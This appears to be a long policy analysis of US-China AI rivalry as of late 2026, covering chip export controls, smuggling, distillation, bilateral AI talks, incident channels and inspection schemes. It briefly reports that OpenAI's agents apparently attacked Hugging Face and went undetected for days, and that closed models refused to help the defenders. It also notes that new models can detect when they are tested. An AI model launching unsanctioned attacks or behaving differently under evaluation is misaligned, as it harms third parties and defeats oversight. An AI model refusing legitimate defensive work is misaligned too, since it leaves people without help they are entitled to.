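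Huawei's total computing power falls as a share of Nvidia's even though its chip production grows, because Nvidia's chips improve faster. McGuire expects Nvidia's best chip to go from five to 17 times as powerful as Huawei's best by late 2027. In the median forecast, Huawei makes a fifth as many chips as Nvidia that year. If each Huawei chip has about a seventeenth of the power of an Nvidia chip, Huawei's total is little more than 1% of Nvidia's.

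Huawei's published plans support this forecast. The chips it announced for 2026 have less processing power than the 910C, perhaps because SMIC struggles to make better ones in quantity. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes more progress by China, with the gap between the two countries' best chips shrinking from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold. Epoch AI compares past chips by raw calculations per second, mostly in years before the controls, while McGuire uses the export rules' measure to forecast future ones. China may well have been catching up until the controls on machines took effect.

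McGuire supports the controls, and his figures are forecasts from a year ago. They also compare two companies rather than two countries. China has other chipmakers and many Nvidia chips bought before the bans, while American companies also use chips Google and Amazon design. Estimates of national totals are less precise. One study Anthropic cited in May projected an American advantage of about 11 times if Washington tightened its controls, compared with 80,000 Hours' figure of roughly 16.

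Chinese companies confirm the shortage. DeepSeek has repeatedly called computing power its biggest constraint, most recently, according to McGuire, in a technical paper from December 2025. Anthropic quotes an unnamed executive at a Chinese cloud company who said that access to controlled American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect. These companies have a reason to complain because they want the chips, but also a reason to avoid looking weak to customers and investors.

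### Chips that got through

In the largest known breach, TSMC sold about 3 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's calculations, to a Chinese company acting for Huawei. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) blames TSMC's lack of basic checks and estimates that the dies gave China as much computing power as a million H100s.

That estimate is plausible. A 910C contains two dies, so 3 million dies would make 1.5 million chips. DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, so those chips would be equivalent to about 900,000 H100s. But Huawei also needs memory to finish the chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis thought that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but complete only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because the United States had restricted memory exports to China.

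| Source of computing power for China | Quantity | Rough equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Dies that TSMC made for Huawei | 3 million | 900,000 to 1 million |
| American chips licensed by May 2026 | almost 880,000 | up to 880,000, if delivered |
| Huawei's 2025 output, median forecast | 400,000 | 240,000 |
| Smuggled chips, estimates by May 2025 | tens of thousands | tens of thousands |

The first and third rows overlap, since Huawei probably used some of TSMC's dies in the chips it made in 2025.

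The smuggling estimates now look too low. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. At about $20,000 a chip, that sum would buy up to 125,000 chips, though part of it paid for the rest of the servers. Tehran Times' *Jensen Huang’s exit leaves a much bigger story unexplained* cites a report that companies linked to the former Megaspeed executive helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia sales through Chinese companies since 2023. It is unknown how much of that equipment was sold in breach of the export rules.

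Enforcement was also slow. Singapore began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025, but the Commerce Department didn't blacklist the company until 23 November 2026. The New York Times reported that the department's inquiry stalled after Nvidia's lawyers contacted an official. A spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

Foreign data centres gave Chinese companies a legal alternative. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their best models on American chips in South-East Asia. When the Megaspeed scandal broke, Chinese companies hurried to rent more capacity abroad before Washington could act. Z.ai's shares fell 12% in a day, evidently because investors thought access to American chips still mattered to the company.

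Chip controls don't directly stop distillation. Anthropic says Chinese companies open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. It cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called this the industry's "back door", and a former ByteDance researcher who said distillation spares companies the work of producing their own training data. Anthropic has an interest in stressing the problem, but Saif Khan's estimate that stopping distillation could almost double the gap suggests the problem is large. Anthropic adds that distillation takes computing power, so a tighter chip supply would make it somewhat harder.

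### Why models are closer than chips

Models can be only months apart despite a sixteenfold gap in computing power, partly because each gain in ability takes a much larger increase in training. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei gives a simplified example in which a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. A company with a tenth of the budget is then one step behind, but its model still solves many of the same tasks.

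The whole field also moves up these steps quickly. According to McGuire, the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Amodei guesses that better methods and hardware cut the cost of reaching a given level of ability about fourfold each year. The two figures overlap because both include better chips. If the leaders' effective training power therefore grows 10- to 17-fold a year, a rival with a sixteenth of the computing power and equally good methods would be 12 to 14 months behind. ChinaTalk estimates almost the same gap, 13 to 14 months, for a China that couldn't follow American companies.

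Copying helps narrow the actual gap to six or seven months. The gap is also smaller because the American total includes the chips of several competing companies, and many of those chips are used to serve customers. A Chinese company only has to match the chips that one American company uses for training and research. In January 2025 Amodei guessed that the major American companies each had only two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek.

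By the same arithmetic, tighter chip controls would have a limited effect. If the gap in computing power grew from 16 to 50 times, the lag would grow only to 17 to 20 months without copying, and it would be shorter with copying. The lag would be longer if the leaders' progress slowed, because a follower would need more time to make up the same difference. Keeping a lead of over a year therefore requires preventing copying as well as chip sales.

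Amodei wrote his essay to rebut the claim that DeepSeek's success proved the controls had failed. He pointed out that DeepSeek's reported stock included H800s, which it had probably bought while they were legal, H20s, which were still legal, and H100s, which someone must have smuggled if the reports were right. He argued that the controls were meant to stop China from getting millions of chips, not to stop a company from getting tens of thousands. He thought millions would be necessary for AI smarter than almost all humans, which he expected in 2026 or 2027. He wrote that a buyer could hide $1 billion of purchases but would find it hard to hide $10 billion.

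The Supermicro case is consistent with that claim, since prosecutors noticed $2.5 billion of diverted servers. But smuggling was only part of the problem, because Chinese companies could also rent chips openly in other countries, and the US government licensed the sale of almost a million.

### Why Beijing held up the H200s

In January 2026 Chinese officials told some technology companies that they would approve H200 purchases only in special cases, such as university research. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026), which relays this report, adds that officials were considering a rule requiring buyers to also purchase a certain proportion of Chinese chips.

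The first H200 deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company could receive up to 100,000 chips, but that most of them had to stay outside the mainland. In November Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing hadn't approved large shipments to the mainland. In July an American official had told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland or Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). If both reports are right, most of the chips in Hong Kong arrived after July.

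McGuire thought China had refused the weaker H20 to get Washington to offer something better. Washington then offered the H200, but Beijing held back again, so bargaining can't be the whole explanation unless Beijing was waiting for Blackwell chips.

Beijing's desire to protect Chinese chipmakers explains more of what it did. By letting companies use Nvidia's chips abroad while keeping most of the chips out of the mainland, it could give those companies computing power and still reserve domestic customers for Huawei. Officials may also distrust the hardware. In July 2025, China's internet regulator asked Nvidia whether the H20 contained hidden features for tracking it or shutting it off. The Chip Security Act's tracking requirement would increase that distrust.

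American forecasts had assumed that China would buy whatever Washington allowed. McGuire warned that exporting 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power that year than it could otherwise make until 2028 or 2029, and Nvidia hoped to regain a large market. Beijing's import policy prevented both outcomes for most of 2026. The November rule now threatens the foreign data centres that made this policy workable, so Beijing may have to choose between a worse shortage and greater reliance on American chips, if it can still get them.

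### Whether the controls helped China's chip industry

Critics say the controls push China to build the industry that Washington fears. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports a claim by Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, that he leads a network of over 2,000 companies aiming to make China more than 70% self-sufficient in the chip supply chain by 2028. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang oversees state funding for technologies that China can't yet make for itself. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a national network, launched in 2022, that links data centres much as a grid links power stations. Futurum thinks Chinese high-bandwidth memory is only one generation behind.

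However, China wanted its own chip industry long before the controls began in 2022. Anthropic points out that Beijing had set up its national chip fund and the Made in China 2025 programme years earlier. Although China is only one generation behind in memory, Anthropic says it can't yet make this memory at scale. The controls have probably made China try harder and progress more slowly, because they guarantee Chinese chipmakers customers while denying them the best machines. Selling the H200 would have done little to weaken China's effort, since Beijing was already limiting purchases to protect it.

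Chip scarcity may also have pushed Chinese companies to train models more cheaply. DeepSeek found ways to save memory and computing power, but Amodei doubts that the controls were the main cause, because DeepSeek had nearly as many chips as its American rivals at the time. He also thinks the savings were normal for the industry. Training costs were falling fourfold a year, and he judged DeepSeek's model far enough behind the best ones that it should have cost about half as much to train. Together, these would bring its cost down to about an eighth of what American companies had spent a year earlier. DeepSeek reported a training cost of about $6 million, and Anthropic had spent "a few $10M's" on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If that means $30 million to $50 million, Anthropic spent five to eight times as much.

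Amodei was comparing a competitor's product with his own and gave no exact cost. Even so, more efficient training doesn't remove the need for chips. American companies can use DeepSeek's published methods on much larger clusters, and testing new methods also takes computing power.

### Lost sales and retaliation

Before the controls, 20% to 25% of Nvidia's revenue came from China. In the quarter to July 2026, customers headquartered in China accounted for $7.9 billion, or about 8% of revenue, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). That figure may include chips they use in other countries. Nvidia has since told investors to expect no revenue from China. ASML has more to lose, because it expects about a fifth of this year's revenue to come from China.

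Export controls have done Nvidia limited harm because it can barely meet American demand and can usually sell the chips China doesn't get to other buyers. If demand for AI fell, losing China would do much more damage. The company has fought the controls hard. In 2025 it led the lobbying against the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers first claim on AI chips. Senator Jim Banks, who wrote the bill, says Nvidia spent $5 million lobbying against it. An industry group that includes Nvidia called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Later, as Congress prepared to require tracking, Nvidia told some foreign customers to install tracking software it had made itself.

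Anthropic has the opposite interest. It competes with Chinese companies, and because it needs enormous amounts of computing power, it also benefits when fewer companies can bid for chips. On the basic facts, McGuire's figures and Chinese companies' complaints are better evidence than the claims of either American company.

The controls have also provoked retaliation. In December 2024, a day after Washington restricted memory exports, China banned sales of gallium and germanium, which are used in electronics, to the United States. It later suspended the ban. In July 2026 Beijing denounced the three bills in Congress as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Nobody knows how much of China's hostility comes from the controls, but in a simple race model even a moderate rise in hostility can cancel the safety benefit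 of a longer lead.

### What each position implies for the controls

Supporters of American leadership are divided over the controls, as Anthropic and Nvidia are. For anyone who cares mainly about the lead in models, the controls on chipmaking machines have the strongest case, because China has found no good replacement for those machines. Huang's argument for spreading American technology everywhere, including China, is weaker than it was in 2025, because Beijing delayed the American chips when Washington offered them.

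Opponents of American leadership see the November rule as further evidence that other countries depend on Washington's permission. The rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but largely exempts companies headquartered in the United States. A Malaysian company may therefore have to wait for a licence to obtain chips for a data centre in its own country, while an American competitor there does not. Washington had already shown with its June order on Anthropic's models that it would also restrict access to the AI itself.

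People who want Chinese companies to compete with American ones have reason to oppose tighter chip controls. McGuire found no large AI data centre outside China that a Chinese company both owned and ran, so countries that want to rent computing power have few alternatives to American companies. But a shortage of chips may give Chinese companies another reason to publish their models, because a company that lacks the chips to serve foreign users can let them run its model on their own hardware.

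People who want to limit the race can see the controls as a provocation or as a way to slow both countries. The controls slow China directly, and by lengthening the American lead they weaken American companies' main argument against slowing down. But as long as Nvidia can sell everything it makes, many of the chips that China doesn't get will go to American companies and speed them up. The controls would slow both sides only if Washington used the extra time to limit its own companies. Chip tracking and data centre checks could help enforce such limits, but so far the United States has limited remote access only for companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes.

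## Whether the two governments can agree on limits

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. American officials say the two presidents also want humans involved in military decisions. But neither government has agreed to limit how powerful its AI may become, and they have no shared way to verify such a limit. Fear of accidents has brought them back to talks since early 2026, but nothing they have promised so far requires either country to slow its AI development.

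### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Their officials met in Geneva the following May. Keaten and Chan report in *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* that the Americans said afterwards they had raised "the misuse of AI" by China and others, while Beijing said it had protested against American "restrictions and pressure".

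Beijing treated the talks largely as a way to steady relations, as climate talks had once been, while Washington sent national security officials to discuss specific risks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. People who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls.

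After Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, in November 2024, the White House said they had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is narrower than keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which is how some accounts describe it. An AI could still search radar data for incoming missiles and advise a president to fire, as long as a person made the decision.

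The promise required little of either government, since neither had shown any sign of wanting a machine to make that decision, and it included no inspections. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, still valued it as proof that the two countries "could actually do something on AI".

### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Sullivan says the incoming Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks. The Los Angeles Times reports that Claude Mythos Preview changed this in spring 2026 by alarming officials in both capitals. Before Trump flew to Beijing in May, a senior American official said the White House wanted a channel of communication on AI.

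The two governments put little about AI in writing at the summit. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither government's account explicitly mentioned competition over technology. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails". Asked what kind, he said "standard guardrails" (The Star, *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi*, 2026). Four days later, China's foreign ministry was more definite, saying the presidents had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI.

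Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first session in New York in September. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed a system for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Yet on the morning of his summit with Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, Xi said beside him that AI must always remain under human control.

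The White House then announced two results, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The first was a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and the second was a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese government's account, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), lists the same two results but uses the term "artificial intelligence".

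China's commerce ministry added that the dialogue is part of the two countries' trade consultations, with He and Bessent in charge, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Both men have direct access to their presidents and can trade a concession on AI for one on something else. But talks about dangerous accidents could now stop because of a tariff dispute. The current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports.

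Some Americans had hoped for much more. In Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a left-leaning think tank proposed five results for September:

- a "red phone" for urgent safety concerns
- a definition of the AI dangers that would justify slowing down
- a working group on how to pace development
- a joint declaration that both sides should publish their research on alignment and control
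- a statement by both presidents on loss of control

The governments agreed on the first. They also arranged to meet again, but not specifically to discuss pacing.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November Bessent said in New York that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about their differences.

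Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day a new American rule on foreign data centres took effect. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese account doesn't mention military AI, any new guardrails, or the second session of the AI dialogue that both governments had promised for November.

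The Americans made their claims a day later, in spoken remarks. Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement.

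Bessent also described the agreement in two ways in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said humans should take part in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". A missile defence system that fires automatically would violate the first version but perhaps not the second. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

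"Joint guardrails" is nevertheless a new position for Trump, who eight weeks earlier wanted to leave AI as it was. He and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They will also need time there for tariffs and the trade truce, but they could put the military agreement in writing or say what the guardrails are.

### How the incident channel could work

Experts interviewed by the American broadcaster VOA say that, for the channel to work, each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and appoint technical staff to send and receive the warnings. Warnings about an incident that affected nuclear command systems should quickly reach both presidents.

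Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group suggests that an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country is a likely trigger for one government to notify the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Washington would have had to tell Beijing about the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face under Triolo's test, but probably not under Chan's.

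Each government can tell the other only what its own companies know. OpenAI's technical report dates the Hugging Face attack to 11–13 July, but the company didn't discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents would be far too long for a spreading cyberattack. Governments may also hesitate to admit an accident that reveals what their best systems can do.

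A hotline also depends on the other side answering. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Regular contact between technical staff may be more reliable in a crisis than a hotline that ministers use only when relations are bad.

Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a research institute affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security, has proposed a shared scale of AI risks and responses. Nuclear regulators have used a seven-level scale for accidents since 1990, but it only rates how serious an event was. If an AI scale also included responses, a low level might, for example, require a government only to notify the other, while a high level might require both to stop similar experiments until they understood what had gone wrong.

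Such a scale would let officials settle the hardest arguments before an emergency. It could also link the incident channel to limits on AI work, because the upper levels would require companies to stop. CICIR's connections suggest that Chinese officials are willing to see the idea discussed, but the proposal isn't government policy.

### What a limit could measure

The computing power used to train a model is the easiest thing to limit. California's SB 53 already applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The table shows how long different numbers of Nvidia's H100 chips would need to reach that threshold. The estimates are based on each chip running at 40% of its top speed of about 1,000 trillion calculations a second and using 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

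| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁶ calculations | Electricity needed |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | 10.6 years | 1 megawatt |
| 10,000 | 9.5 months | 14 megawatts |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 140 megawatts |

Inspectors could therefore ignore universities and small companies. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would be hard to detect, because it would use no more electricity than many factories.

A fixed limit would also become weaker as methods improved. If the computing power needed for the same result fell by two-thirds each year, after two years 10²⁶ calculations would produce a model that takes nine times as many today. Distillation would weaken the limit further. The governments would have to lower the limit regularly, and each reduction would need a new negotiation.

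The two governments could instead limit what models can do, such as breaking into a defended network or doing AI research without human help. This would address the danger more directly. But inspectors would need access to models that companies haven't released, and the newest models can often detect when they are being tested. A sensible agreement would probably use computing power to decide which projects need inspection, and tests of ability to decide which ones must stop.

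### How inspectors could check it

A chip registry would record who owns each advanced chip and where it is. It is feasible because only a few factories make such chips. The registry would be incomplete at first, since companies have already bought millions of these chips and smugglers have moved some to unknown places.

Satellites can spot large data centres by their buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. But from outside, a data centre training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions. Inspectors inside could learn more, but their access could also expose the company's secrets.

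Chips could also provide evidence of their location and use. A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a coded message from a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This doesn't show what the chip is calculating. To check that, Yonadav Shavit proposed in a 2023 paper, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and inspectors would check that the snapshots matched it.

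Some parts of this system exist in December 2026. American export licences record where many chips go, Congress will probably require exporters to track the chips, and Nvidia has written tracking software. CAISI tests Chinese models once their developers publish them. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised outside evaluators permanent access.

But these are American measures, and most are designed to monitor foreigners. Neither government has the right to inspect the other's data centres. China would especially need to inspect American ones, because the United States has far more computing power. Beijing has already asked Nvidia whether its chips contain hidden tracking features, so it is very unlikely to accept an American-made reporting device unless Chinese engineers could examine the design. American officials would want the same for Huawei's chips.

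### What would happen after a breach

The longer inspectors take to discover a breach, the more the cheating country gains. Suppose both countries promise to develop AI at half speed and one secretly continues at full speed. It gains one month for every two months it cheats, so if inspectors catch it after six months, it has gained three. If both had promised to stop completely, it would have gained the full six months, which is about the size of the present American lead. Late discovery therefore does less harm under a slowdown than under a complete stop, unless AI is improving itself so fast that even three months would matter.

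If one government broke an agreement to limit AI development, the other could respond by resuming development at full speed, which would be easy and credible. Washington could also cut off chip sales to China. But it already refuses to sell China its best chips, so it has little left to withhold unless it first relaxes those controls as part of a deal. The two governments have not publicly agreed on any response to a breach.

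### The missile treaty of 1987

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty is an encouraging precedent, because the United States and the Soviet Union deeply distrusted each other and still let inspectors in. They banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991.

Each side declared how many missiles it had and where they were. Inspectors visited the declared sites to check the numbers, watched the missiles being destroyed and could return at short notice. American inspectors were also stationed outside a factory at Votkinsk in Russia, which had made the banned SS-20 missile and still made a permitted one with a similar lower stage. They used X-ray equipment to make sure that containers meant for the permitted missile did not carry SS-20s out of the factory. Soviet inspectors watched a factory in Utah.

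Advanced chips also come from a small number of factories, so inspectors could count them at the gate in much the same way. Large data centres, like missile bases, are hard to hide from satellites. The comparison fails in other respects:

- Finding a single banned missile proved a breach. Chips and data centres are legal and useful, so inspectors would have to prove what someone had done with them.
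- Governments owned the missiles. Private companies own the AI models, and an inspector could steal a model by copying a file.
- Both sides kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so neither gave up its main defence. A limit on AI would restrict the technology that many officials in both countries consider most important.
- The negotiations began in 1981 and took six years. AI companies release stronger models every few months.

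The treaty's end is also a warning that detecting a violation may not be enough to stop it. Inspections stopped in 2001, as the treaty had provided, but American intelligence still noticed a missile that the United States considered banned. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing it, which Russia denied. No penalty made Russia give up the missile, and after five years of argument the United States withdrew.

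The 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspection system, did far worse. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for almost two decades.

### Whether shared fear is enough

Some doubt that China would accept limits in good faith. Sullivan says Chinese officials "naturally" see any American proposal to restrict a capability as a trap. The Los Angeles Times says Washington came to regret earlier deals with Beijing on trade and hacking because it thought the deals had put American companies at a disadvantage. Chris McGuire, the chip analyst and former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship allows. He thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

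Bessent summed up the sceptical view in September, when he said the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Chinese officials can say the same about Americans and cite Trump's speeches as evidence. Before the September talks, Chinese state television set two conditions in a post. Washington should distinguish real security threats from ordinary technological competition and prove, including through independent audits, that any rules bind its own companies.

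The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly met the second condition. That assessment is generous, because the Center's main example is an Illinois law that doesn't take effect until January 2027 or require independent audits until January 2028, and the White House accord that companies signed in September is voluntary.

Other countries share some of the Chinese suspicion. According to Roytburg, Pakistan warned the UN Security Council that measures taken in the name of safety must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

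People who are more hopeful reply that an agreement needs self-interest rather than trust. The Center for American Progress argues that the CCP probably fears an uncontrollable model from a hurried American company more than one from a Chinese company, which gives Beijing a selfish reason to want American companies to be careful.

Changes in both governments' behaviour fit this view. In Geneva, Chinese officials treated loss of control as an academic matter and preferred to discuss chips. In Shenzhen, Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under control, even though Washington was tightening its chip rules that same week. Trump accepted the idea of guardrails after a series of AI incidents and, as KJZZ notes, while serious technology outages were causing him trouble at home. Both presidents also wanted a successful summit, which may also have influenced them.

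The sceptics are right that the measures the two governments have accepted so far, warnings and human control of weapons, slow neither of them down. But the danger of cheating is a reason to insist on inspections rather than refuse every agreement. In September, Dario Amodei suggested to the Security Council that countries begin with something all of them could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify each other's promises before trying anything harder.

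A harder agreement would also have to divide the burden between the two countries. Limits on publishing powerful models would hurt China more, because its best-known models are open. They would also hurt others. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the Security Council that closed American models refused to help his team fight off OpenAI's agents, so the team used an open Chinese one. Limits on training would hurt the United States more, because it would have to leave more computing power unused. Neither government is likely to accept a limit that mainly hurts its own companies, so an agreement would probably have to include both kinds of limit.
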